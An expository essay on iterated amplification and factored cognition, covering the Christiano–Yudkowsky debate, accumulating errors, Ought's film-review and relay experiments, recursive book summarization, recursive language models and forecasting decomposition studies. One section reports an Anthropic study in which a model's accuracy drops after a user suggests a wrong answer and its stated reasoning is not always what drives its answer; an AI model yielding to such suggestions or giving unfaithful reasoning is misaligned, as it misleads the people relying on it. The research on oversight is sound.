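We can trust the finished system on a question nobody can check only if repeated small gains bring it to the right answer or close to it. This is a much stronger claim than saying that each round of training brings some improvement, and the weaker claim does not imply it. Suppose a judge scores 50 out of 100 at first, gains 10 points in the first round, and gains half the previous amount in each later round. The judge improves in every round but never reaches 70.

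That example assumes that someone can read off the score. Iterated amplification has no outside standard. The overseer who produces the new answers also decides, through the way H combines them, what counts as an improvement. Suppose H adds delays to waiting times. With training, X might learn to estimate both quantities to the second. The verdict would then keep improving by H's standard, because the sums would get closer to 3.8 and 5.8, and the system would become steadily more confident in the worse design.

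The puzzle experiments had the same feature, but it was harmless there. Training moved on to larger puzzles whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of the answers in its dataset. Under amplification, the composite of H′ and X produced those answers, so X advanced by agreeing with its overseer. This was safe because H's rules were correct, and the researchers could confirm the results against the true solutions.

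Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, described a similar problem in a March 2018 critique of Christiano's approach, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. He imagined a neural network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to predict the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, starts the first network from there, trains the second network to predict the result of 200 further steps, and so on. If the original network stops improving after a while, repeating this process won't improve the play beyond that point, only reach it sooner. The setup includes no outside signal of who is winning, so there is nothing to learn from except the judgments that the original network settles on.

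Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he believed that people, even if each has only a short time, eventually converge on good enough answers. This is a strong claim, and it is more about people than about machine learning. It might be true of many questions and false of others. Someone who adds two averages might correct the sum after imagining a typical passenger's morning, but won't correct it just by looking at it for longer.

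### How random errors accumulate

A perfectly faithful decomposition still needs correct subanswers. Suppose each question splits into three and the splitting goes four levels deep, which makes 3⁴ = 81 questions at the bottom. Suppose also that the final answer depends on all 81, and that each subanswer is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are right is

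0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44.

So a tree of very reliable workers would be more likely than not to contain an error that spoils the answer. Fortunately the remedy is cheap. H can put each question to three copies and take the majority. At least two of three independent attempts are right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997,

and 0.9997⁸¹ ≈ 0.98. Three times as many calls reduce the chance of failure from 56% to about 2%.

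Many judgments also tolerate more error in their parts than this calculation assumes. If H adds up 81 independent cost estimates, each typically off by $1 million in either direction, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about $9 million instead of $81 million. Errors do the most damage in long chains of reasoning in which each step relies on the one before.

Christiano and colleagues used another kind of averaging in their experiments, generating the training answers with a running average of X over 1,000 batches instead of the latest version of X. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable.

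More computation can therefore reduce random error, so it is not a very serious objection to the method. But all these remedies require the errors to be at least partly independent, and copies of one model are likely to share many of their mistakes. If three copies misread a contract in the same way, they will all vote for the misreading. Voting also doesn't fix an unfaithful decomposition like the one in the table above, where every subanswer was already correct.

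### Yudkowsky's challenge

Yudkowsky's main objection was that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but Yudkowsky thought the room as a whole could, even though the man doesn't. In that case the man can't influence what the replies mean, so if one of them is an order for dinner, his taste in food makes no difference to it. A tree of well-meaning people could likewise carry out a plan that none of them would approve of, because none of them understands it.

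When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what an undistilled tree would look like in practice, Christiano described people who each live for a day and pass messages to one another without anyone having the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but fair. The one-day limit matters because the 111,111 people in the tree described earlier would together put in about 300 years of work, but none of them would have more than a day's experience of the problem.

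Christiano had asked for a specific task that such a system could not do. Yudkowsky proposed inventing Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. The workers in his example know arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their day, when they stop. He picked this method because he knew of no everyday comparison, like acceleration for a second derivative, that would let someone without calculus use it in a design.

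Either answer to his challenge is a problem for amplification. If the workers can't invent the method, the tree is not capable enough. If they do it by following steps that none of them understands, they are in effect running a program, and their good intentions don't determine what it does. Trusting the tree requires a narrower assumption about when good parts make a good whole, and Yudkowsky did not know which one Christiano had in mind.

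Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such pressures, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents can still carry out harmful optimization together, and that the method fails if they do. He thought the disagreement was about "the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions and then running tests. He also thought that trees of this kind could do things he considered harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization. Yudkowsky conceded that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but as he understood it, the training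 method ruled this out, because people could not supply enough examples if each one took a month.

Christiano's reply only partly answers the challenge when the task is to judge distant consequences. In the transit example, the person who knows that one train in five is late never sees the timetable. Even if she cares about stranded passengers, she has no reason to mention them. The tree's verdict is wrong even though nobody in it is optimizing for anything harmful. Avoiding harmful optimization may prevent deliberate deception, but an accurate verdict also requires someone to consider the relevant facts together.

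### What organizations are evidence for

Christiano and colleagues supported their assumption by pointing to human organizations, which often do much better than any one member could. Skeptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same organizations. Ten engineers can build a machine that none of them could build alone, but they do it by talking constantly, until each knows a lot about the others' work. Replacing them with a hundred engineers who each have a tenth of the time would probably wreck the project. The best fix for a braking problem may be a change to the timetable, and only someone who knows about both will see it.

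Assembly lines show that some work divides into very small steps, but only after someone has designed the product and the steps. Iterated amplification needs each person to do only a small part, so it doesn't help that a hundred people can always match one person by letting one of them do the whole job. Because the splitting is recursive, every important subproblem must either divide well or be small enough for one person, and a single subproblem that does neither can spoil the result.

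Christiano and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Copies of X can work one after another, each starting when the previous one has finished, whereas a city can't wait for a thousand people to do the same. Tasks that are hard to do in parallel are therefore less of an obstacle for copies of X than for human teams. Working in sequence also helps H find interactions. After learning that one train in five is four minutes late, H can ask what happens to the passengers who were going to change trains. But each copy still receives only what earlier copies wrote down and H passed on, so the familiarity an engineer builds up over months has to fit into a few messages. In the experiments, answering one question took between three and ten calls to X.

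The copies also have no careers to advance, because each is trained only to solve the problem it is given. Christiano and colleagues expected this to remove the trouble that incentives, politics and conflicting preferences cause in human organizations. Once a good procedure for working together is learned, all the copies can use it, whereas a company has to teach it to every new employee. These differences make it unsafe to predict failure from the record of bureaucracies alone.

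But many organizations fail even though their members mean well. Two honest departments that share a goal can still have to do a lot of work to find out how a week's delay in one would affect the other. Good intentions also don't determine which messages get passed on. Suppose ten people report to each coordinator, and each coordinator passes on the most striking report. After five levels, the person at the top reads the most striking of 100,000 reports, which may well be an alarming mistake, even though everyone was trying to help. Hubinger calls this memetic selection, because ideas are selected for how well they spread. He hopes that designers can keep it out of the tree, since they control what the people in it do. For example, they could tell coordinators to pass on a random sample of reports as well as the striking ones.

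Another reply is that the finished model need not work like an organization, since X may learn to treat a problem as a whole, as Christiano and colleagues noted. This answers the complaint that bureaucracies are slow, but it does less for accuracy because X is still trained to match the tree's answers. If X accounted for the whole journey and estimated that passengers would lose 6.0 minutes under design A, training would push its estimate back toward the tree's 3.8. At best, a holistic model might smooth out H's scattered mistakes, since a simple pattern is easier to learn than a list of exceptions.

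### Expertise that nobody can spell out

Some experts reach correct judgments without being able to say how, which leaves nothing obvious to divide. According to Hubinger, imitative amplification should be capable enough to compete with other ways of building AI if people can always break a task they can't do into easier ones, but not if hard tasks require intuitive flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce. He adds that only the people who supply the training data need the skill of breaking tasks down, so trainers could select and teach them.

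The forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* asks, roughly, whether a tree of people could know whatever the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan knew. Ramanujan was famous for solving problems in sudden leaps, and the post recalls an example. A street has from 50 to 500 houses, numbered in order from 1. The house numbers on either side of one house add up to the same total. The problem is to find that house's number and the number of houses on the street. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems, and said that this was simple.

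A tree can easily answer the question as asked. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, so H can have copies of X check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square for each possible n. This takes 451 small subquestions, one of which finds the answer, n = 288 and x = 204. None of them leads to Ramanujan's general solution, but rewriting the condition as (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1 does, because the whole-number solutions of this equation come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2. Once someone has had that idea, other people can check it line by line. So checking the solution divides well into smaller questions even if discovering it didn't, and that may be enough for an overseer who only has to judge proposals.

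A reader of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* doubted that Ramanujan's thinking was wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, and argued that a system able to imitate today's Fields Medalists should be able to imitate him too. This may be right, but it puts the insight inside a single component instead of dividing it. The tree would then depend on a copy of a genius having the right idea within a day, from whatever part of the problem it was shown. Without such a copy, the tree might have to work out how the expert's mind reaches its results, which could take far more effort than solving the original problem.

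Tacit judgment is a bigger problem when nobody can check its results. A planner with thirty years' experience might look at design A and say that the central station won't work, but be unable to explain why. H could show her variations of the plan, with longer connections or fewer platforms, and find out which changes remove her unease. That may well uncover the missed connections. If it doesn't, H has to decide how much an unexplained warning should count against seventeen explained answers. Unlike Ramanujan's solution, the warning has no proof that anyone can check before the city builds the station.

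## What happened when people and language models judged in pieces

Nobody can check the planner's warning about the central station without building the station. Researchers testing decomposition therefore chose easier material. Most took texts or puzzles that one person could master alone and showed each judge only a fragment, so they could compare the combined verdict with the right answer.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

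Ought, a research organization, ran the most direct test. It studied *factored cognition*, its term for solving a hard problem by dividing it into small tasks for people who each know little about the whole problem. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers tested whether such people can together tell a true claim about a text from a false one.

The experiment used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or at least 90% confident that it was false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then built a *claim tree*, an argument for the claim made up of a few subclaims and short quotations supporting each. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations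 meant to undermine each step.

The judges did not have access to the review. In some steps, a judge saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. In the others, a judge saw a single subclaim with its quotations. At least four judges rated each step from 0% to 100%. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Some of the judgments are of simpler versions of these trees, in which judges saw only the claim (depth 0) or the claim with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full trees have depth 2 and contain about four steps each.

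A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed. To decide whether a step passed, the researchers took a percentile of its judges' ratings, such as the median, and compared it with a threshold. They chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, and the results depended heavily on that choice. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

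| A step passes if | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st percentile of ratings is above 23% | 69% | 91% | 42% |
| the 1st percentile is above 29% | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 59% | 60% | 50% |
| the median is above 75% | 55% | 60% | 25% |

Of the 49 claims, 25 were false, so a rule that rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The best setting was right on 34 claims, or 69%. It accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, and rejected 14 true ones. That might suit an overseer who mainly wants to avoid approving something false. But the settings were picked to fit only 49 trees, so the same rule would probably do somewhat worse on new reviews.

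The 1st percentile of a handful of ratings is almost the same as the lowest rating, so under the best setting one very doubtful judge was enough to get a claim rejected. Most judges tended to believe what they read, and the average rating was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. An overseer who averaged the judgments would have approved many false claims, because the useful information often came from a dissenter.

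Iterated amplification depends on larger trees giving better verdicts than smaller ones, and the study doesn't show this. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Depth-1 trees reached 65% accuracy with their own best settings, and Ought could not say whether depth 2 was better. Some depth-2 judges also had more to read, with up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges had 200 characters of quotations. The experts who wrote the claims were staff who knew the study's purpose and had instructions to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support well, so a random claim about a review might have been harder.

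### Evidence that was missing, and evidence that was everywhere

The researchers also examined individual mistakes in the setting with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold, where 9 false claims had passed and 12 true ones had failed. These mistakes are more informative about hard-to-measure outcomes than the accuracy figures are.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One such claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The tree's four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics, emphasized its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that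 none of the subclaims connected his excitement to the politics, although together they seem to establish the claim.

The expert who wrote the rebuttals couldn't point out the omission either, because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation from the review could show what it left out. Ought proposed letting rebuttals make their own claims, which would probably have helped here because the expert had read everything. Nobody has read everything in the transit comparison, so a person who might object to a missing consequence is in much the same position as the judges.

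Other mistakes arose because the meaning of the text was spread over too many sentences to quote. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Elsewhere the review made clear that they were immature adults, mentioning for instance that one was a college graduate. The researchers described the structure of such cases with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

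P(S given q) > 0.6, but P(S given q and t) < 0.1.

A rebuttal could contain only 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the necessary context was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

The same difficulty led judges to reject true claims. In six of the 12 cases, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. One review has a paragraph about the daily humiliations of a woman named Ruth, who works with a racist resident at a nursing home, sits in traffic behind a smoking truck, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a man in a bar. The critic doesn't call the film good in any one sentence, but a reader of the whole paragraph can tell that the critic admired it.

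Larger trees might recover some of this evidence, depending on how H combines the answers. Suppose a text contains ten independent clues, each 1.3 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, a judge who sees one clue should rate the claim at about 57%. If H requires every step to reach 60%, H rejects the claim. If H multiplies the ratios instead, the odds become about 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. So dividing the work need not lose weak evidence that is spread across a text. But this calculation only works if each clue can be understood separately. A judge can infer very little about the quality of a film from the truck's smoke without having read about the nursing home and the bar.

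Evans (2020) acknowledged in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a post announcing the study, that the method was brittle even for arguments with one to five steps. Wei Dai, a reader, later asked whether this was Ought's last update on factored cognition. He considered the experiments inconclusive and couldn't find the further ones Ought had talked about.

### Ten minutes each

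The film study followed some rougher trials in 2018. In one, programmers worked in relay on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before someone else took over. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four, and estimate that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle.

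The total time averaged a little over an hour per puzzle, which might have been enough for many solo players. But the time was unevenly distributed, some volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and few had much practice working this way. Goldhaber, who led the project, did not think the trial settled anything about factored cognition, because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software might equally explain the failures.

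The longest chain had 41 players, who together worked for nearly seven hours. Their program still had an error in one line at the end. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the code, which was difficult in the ten minutes each player had. In another puzzle, after 13 attempts, the answer was wrong by only 0.00000001. An error of that size wouldn't matter in a transit forecast, but without Project Euler's automatic check, the players would have struggled to tell it from a serious one.

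One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole ten-minute turn reading it. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the full puzzle. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes and listing next steps for the next player. This is a sensible use of a turn, but it only works if they know what the next player will need.

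In a progress update, Ought (2018) also described seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people divided questions into trees. Most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours of work, so they finished only a few. The organizers were confident that more practice and time would make the questions reliably solvable, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". They suspected that the time limit made the task needlessly difficult, and proposed limiting how much each person could read and write instead. The extra labor matters less if copies of a model do most of it, but people still have to produce the demonstrations that H′ learns from.

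### Summaries by people who hadn't read the book

An OpenAI project that included Christiano came much closer to iterated amplification. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, at a time.

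A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined several summaries together for the model to summarize again, and this repeated until one summary of the book remained. People wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the model learned to produce summaries that people would prefer. They didn't have to read the book, because they compared each summary only with the text it was made from, which was either a passage or a group of earlier summaries. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

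The method differed from iterated amplification because a fixed program did all the splitting and the researchers did not train a model to go straight from a book to its summary. As in iterated amplification, though, it used a model's lower-level answers to help people judge higher-level ones.

Afterwards, people who had read the whole books judged the results. The researchers took 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for the model to have seen, and had two people read each one, write a summary and rate the machine's summaries from 1 to 7. The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which machine summary was better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but human summaries were much better on average.

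Readers also rated the complete summaries clearly lower than labelers had rated the individual pieces. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating across levels. A labeler who compares a summary with the lower-level summaries it was based on can't penalize it for omitting something those summaries had already left out. Each judgment can therefore be favorable and correct on its own terms, even if the complete summary disappoints someone who has read the book.

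The model also misread passages for lack of context. In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. To help prevent such errors, the program supplied summaries of earlier passages along with each new one. Those summaries can't show that a seemingly trivial detail in a mystery novel will matter in the last chapter.

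Some themes are spread so thinly across a book that no single passage shows them clearly. Suppose each of a novel's 40 chapters has one sentence suggesting that two sisters are growing apart. Someone who has to shorten a chapter to a tenth of its length will reasonably leave that sentence out. If this happens in every chapter, the summary of the book loses its main theme. Wu and colleagues gave slowly building love or resentment as an example, and said that which tasks can be decomposed was still an open question. The social effects of a transit line may be lost in the same way. One district might have a slightly longer walk to school and another might lose a shop, and neither change would be important enough to include in a district report.

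Training on the higher levels of the tree brought little benefit. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers thought that errors passed up from the lower levels, and changes in the summaries there, might have made this training difficult. The results show that people can supervise a useful summary of a book they haven't read, but give less support to the hope that adding levels keeps improving quality.

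Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they can avoid the mistake about the dance. They still face the same limitation when material is too large to read in one pass, and so does any overseer who reads only summaries.

### Finding the faulty step

By 2023 Ought was applying decomposition to Elicit, its AI research assistant. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a programmer starts with a simple way of splitting a task, runs it with a language model on examples with known answers, finds the step that caused each mistake, improves that step and tries again. Despite the similar name, this isn't iterated amplification, because no model learns to imitate the combined answers.

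The researchers used a language model from 2022 and improved on the simple method that Elicit had been using. For medical trials, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% in describing the placebo and from 53% to 70% in reporting how well participants had followed the treatment. On a set of questions about papers on language technology, accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. The tests were small, and the one on placebo descriptions covered only 20 trials.

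Much of the improvement came from finding the right paragraphs. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, the programmers had the model list the groups of patients, describe each group and consider whether any had received a placebo, as a person might. They also had it answer the question for each paragraph separately and combine the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, almost entirely because of the paragraph-by-paragraph search. A simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, although it could describe the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases. On the papers about language technology, selecting paragraphs better raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding worked examples from experts raised it to 69%. The study gives good evidence that decomposition helps when the relevant facts are scattered through a long document, and weaker evidence that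 it helps with difficult judgments about those facts.

Reppert and colleagues motivated their work partly with long-range forecasts and the policy decisions that rely on them. They argued that rewarding only forecasts that look good may make a system worse in just the ways that are hard to measure, so people should supervise the reasoning instead. But the programmers in the study knew which reasoning to repair because they could "always have access to the correct answer". Someone debugging a thirty-year forecast doesn't have that answer, so they can find contradictions and bad arithmetic but can't trace a wrong forecast back to the step that caused it.

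A model can also fail to combine correct subanswers. Reppert and colleagues cite Press and colleagues, who found in 2022 that language models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. This error rate fell when the models explicitly asked and answered follow-up questions.

### Keeping the pieces apart

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied what a model gains or loses when it answers its subquestions separately. They tested a model from the Claude 1.3 generation on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model could reason freely before answering, a method called chain of thought. It could write out subquestions and answer them in one continuous text. It could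 also send each subquestion to a fresh copy of itself, which saw only "When was the band The Shins formed?" and returned 1996.

To test whether the answer depended on the stated steps, the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning, let the model continue, and recorded how often the final answer changed. They also measured how much accuracy fell when they added a user message suggesting a wrong answer.

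| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The protection against a wrong suggestion came from separating the contexts. Writing subquestions in one continuous text made the model more susceptible than chain of thought did. A fresh copy of the model that was asked only when a band formed has no information about what the user would like to hear. In the transit comparison, someone estimating maintenance costs could likewise work without knowing which design the mayor prefers. This is an advantage of component judgments over a single overseer who reads the whole file, including the mayor's letter.

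The separation also removed useful context, and accuracy was about four points lower than with chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the original question, got no answer, and repeated it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether further training would close the accuracy gap. They tested only one model and four kinds of question, and they couldn't observe the model's actual reasoning to check their measures against it.

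Their test with inserted mistakes doesn't require a known correct answer, which makes it useful for outcomes no one can measure. A researcher could alter the ridership estimate in a decomposed comparison of two transit systems and see whether the verdict changes. This would show whether the verdict depends on the estimate, but not whether the estimate is accurate or whether H asked about everything important.

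In all these studies, either people or fixed instructions determined what a good decomposition looked like. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) tried to learn this from people's repairs of programs written by a model. It judged a way of dividing a program by its "assistive value", meaning how feasible and how fast the repair becomes. Earlier work had often split code every fixed number of lines or copied examples written by the researchers. Learning from actual repairs is a more direct way to find splits that help people. In programming, one can run the repaired program on test cases to see whether it works. For a long-term plan, a decomposition might make people quick and confident without making their corrections any better, and no test would reveal this.

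### A million correct steps

The studies up to 2024 are now mostly of historical interest as measures of what models can do. Researchers have since used far more capable models to carry out much longer decompositions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

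Each model call handled one step, and several calls voted on each step. The system completed the whole sequence without a mistake. Without voting, even a model that made only one error in a million steps would have had about a 35% chance of finishing without one. Most steps needed only the minimum number of votes, and the number still undecided fell steeply after that, so almost all the cost came from the first three calls per step. The system also solved the puzzle with a simple rule that chose the first candidate to get three votes.

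A few steps took many more votes than the rest, which the researchers noted as a possible concern. The uneven vote counts suggest that model calls sometimes make the same mistake instead of independent ones. The system filtered suspect responses to reduce this problem.

The result largely answers the worry that long chains of reasoning must fail because small random errors accumulate. It provides little evidence about whether tasks can be decomposed faithfully, because in the Towers of Hanoi, as in the 2018 puzzles, a short known procedure determines every move and the arrangement of the disks contains all the context that anyone needs.

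### Models that choose their own pieces

A more flexible approach lets the model decide how to divide the material. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed keeping a long document outside the model's input and letting the model explore it by writing code. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes the model as reading fragments, extracting information, calling further copies of itself to answer subquestions and adding their answers to a record. On OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about long texts, the method still did well at a million tokens, while models that read everything in one pass had become much worse by that length.

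Models can now find usable subquestions themselves, at least for this kind of question. The 2018 puzzles did not test this ability. The OOLONG results also reverse an older argument about dividing a text, which was that a single reader able to hold the whole text has the advantage of context. A model that reads a million tokens at once may integrate them poorly because its attention is spread over too many of them.

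Adding a second level of recursion didn't help when Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced the method with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The original work had used one level by default and suggested deeper recursion as a next step. In Wang's tests, one level improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks. Performance fell with two levels, or when the task was a simple search for a fact in a long text, and running times rose enormously, in one instance from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Wang attributed the decline to "overthinking". A study with one researcher, two models and two benchmarks is too narrow to establish a general law, but the film reviews and book summaries also showed no clear benefit from additional levels, of which HCH has infinitely many.

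Researchers have also begun to train models to work this way. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that open a separate workspace for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer. The copy working on a subproblem has access only to that workspace. This is close to the arrangement Christiano and colleagues had in mind for H, and it is equally vulnerable to losing facts that nobody asked about.

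### Where the right answers came from

Researchers could score all of these experiments because they had something to compare the results with, though the standard differed:

| Source of the standard | Experiments |
|---|---|
| A rule or a program that can check the result | Towers of Hanoi (Meyerson and colleagues), the programming relay (Goldhaber and Evans), competitive programming |
| Answers written down in advance | Multiple-choice questions (Radhakrishnan and colleagues), research papers (Reppert and colleagues), long texts (Wang) |
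| The judgment of someone who had read everything | Film reviews (Ought), novels (Wu and colleagues) |
| Nothing, because no one could know or agree on the answer | None |

The film review and novel tasks come closest to the judgments iterated amplification was meant for, because they required interpreting a text and deciding what mattered. They are also where judgments of the parts most clearly failed to combine into a good judgment of the whole. The comparison with the Towers of Hanoi is limited evidence, because the film study used people with a few hundred characters of text to read and the novel study used GPT-3. But even better judges can't recover information that the decomposition left out of every piece.

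All eight tasks in the table were difficult either because they were large or because the researchers had restricted what each judge could see. A person with enough time and skill could have worked through any of them in full. None required estimating future consequences or what would have happened under another plan.

One possible way around this is to develop a decomposition on questions with known answers and then use it on questions without them. Reppert and colleagues found that the method that worked best on medical trials also worked best, without further tuning, on papers about language technology. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the change of subject was modest and the answer was somewhere in the paper in both cases. A more demanding test could use transit plans from the 1990s. Judges would receive only the documents available at the time, divide the comparison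 among themselves and predict how the chosen system would perform. Researchers would then look up what happened. The judges would have to be ignorant of the outcome, which would be hard to ensure with a language model that may have read about it in training.

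## What forecasting research shows about estimating in parts

Forecasters were advising people to divide hard estimates into easier ones long before anyone proposed training AI systems this way, and before they had much evidence that it worked. In *Research on Forecasting*, Armstrong (1986) reviewed 25 years of studies and found the advice reasonable but the evidence "meager". Most of the studies since 1975 ask people for quantities that the researchers can look up, such as a country's yearly tobacco production, so the researchers can compare the errors of people who guess the total with the errors of people who estimate its parts.

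### A worked estimate

An *additive* decomposition splits a quantity into pieces that sum to the whole, and a *multiplicative* one writes it as a product of factors. A question that Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, put to students combines the two. It asks how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Students with the divided version estimated the population, the share of people who used each product, how much they used per day, how much of each product a pound of tobacco makes, and the share of production that went abroad. These are invented answers, for a population of 200 million:

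| Product | Users | Used per person per day | Made from one pound | Pounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 60 million | 20 | 400 | 1,095 million |
| Cigars | 10 million | 2 | 50 | 146 million |
| Pipe tobacco | 10 million | 0.1 pouch | 8 pouches | 46 million |
| Chewing tobacco | 4 million | 0.25 bag | 5 bags | 73 million |

The products add up to 1,360 million pounds. If growers exported 40% of their tobacco, this is the other 60%, so they produced about 2,270 million pounds. That estimate is 1.26 times the correct answer of 1,800 million.

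The effect of an error depends heavily on which estimate is wrong. Doubling the number of pipe smokers raises the total by only 3%, because pipe tobacco is a small term in a sum. Doubling the cigarettes per smoker raises it by 80%. Doubling the population doubles the total, because it is a factor in all four rows.

Armstrong and colleagues gave five such questions to 151 students at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. About half guessed directly, and half answered in parts, using breakdowns written by people who didn't know the answers. The researchers scored each guess by what is now called the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A guess five times too high and one five times too low both scored 5.

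On the tobacco question, the median direct guess was off by a factor of 103 in one group of students, 18 in another and 9 in a third. The median estimates in parts were off by factors of 2.1, 7.4 and 5.7. Working in parts was significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons across all questions and groups. It was worse in one, where it was off by a factor of 6.0 and direct guessing by 5.9. It helped least with the number of American families, which most students could guess fairly well.

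The hardest question was about a chewing-gum contest in which high-school students in and around Philadelphia sent in 66.5 million handwritten postcards to win a rock concert. Even the estimates made in parts were typically off by a factor of more than 100. The published paper mistakenly gave the number as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated it without comment. Dividing that number by the area's population of about five million would have exposed the mistake, because each person would have had to write some 13,000 cards. Decomposition can therefore help people check an answer as well as produce one.

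An amplified overseer also has to come up with the parts of a question. In a side test, 11 students who made their own breakdowns did worse on both questions than 11 who were given one, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, later trained people to build breakdowns to check someone else's answer, which is close to what an overseer does. The trainees could learn to build complete and useful breakdowns, but a false fact in a breakdown could seriously bias the result.

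### Ten quantities, guessed whole and in parts

MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found in 1988, using 16 problems much like those of 1975, that estimating in parts improved accuracy. By the early 1990s this strategy, called decomposition, looked widely useful and low-risk. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that this view was too optimistic, and that decomposition would help mainly with very large numbers that people don't know.

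They first reanalyzed 15 problems from the two earlier studies. Six of the 1988 problems had answers of more than seven digits, and people disagreed widely on them. The typical error ratio on these fell from 99.3 for direct guesses to 3.0 for estimates in parts. On three similar problems from 1975, it fell from 18.0 to 5.7. But five other 1988 problems had smaller answers on which people largely agreed, and there the ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.3. On the remaining problem, which also had a smaller answer, it fell from 5.4 to 2.3.

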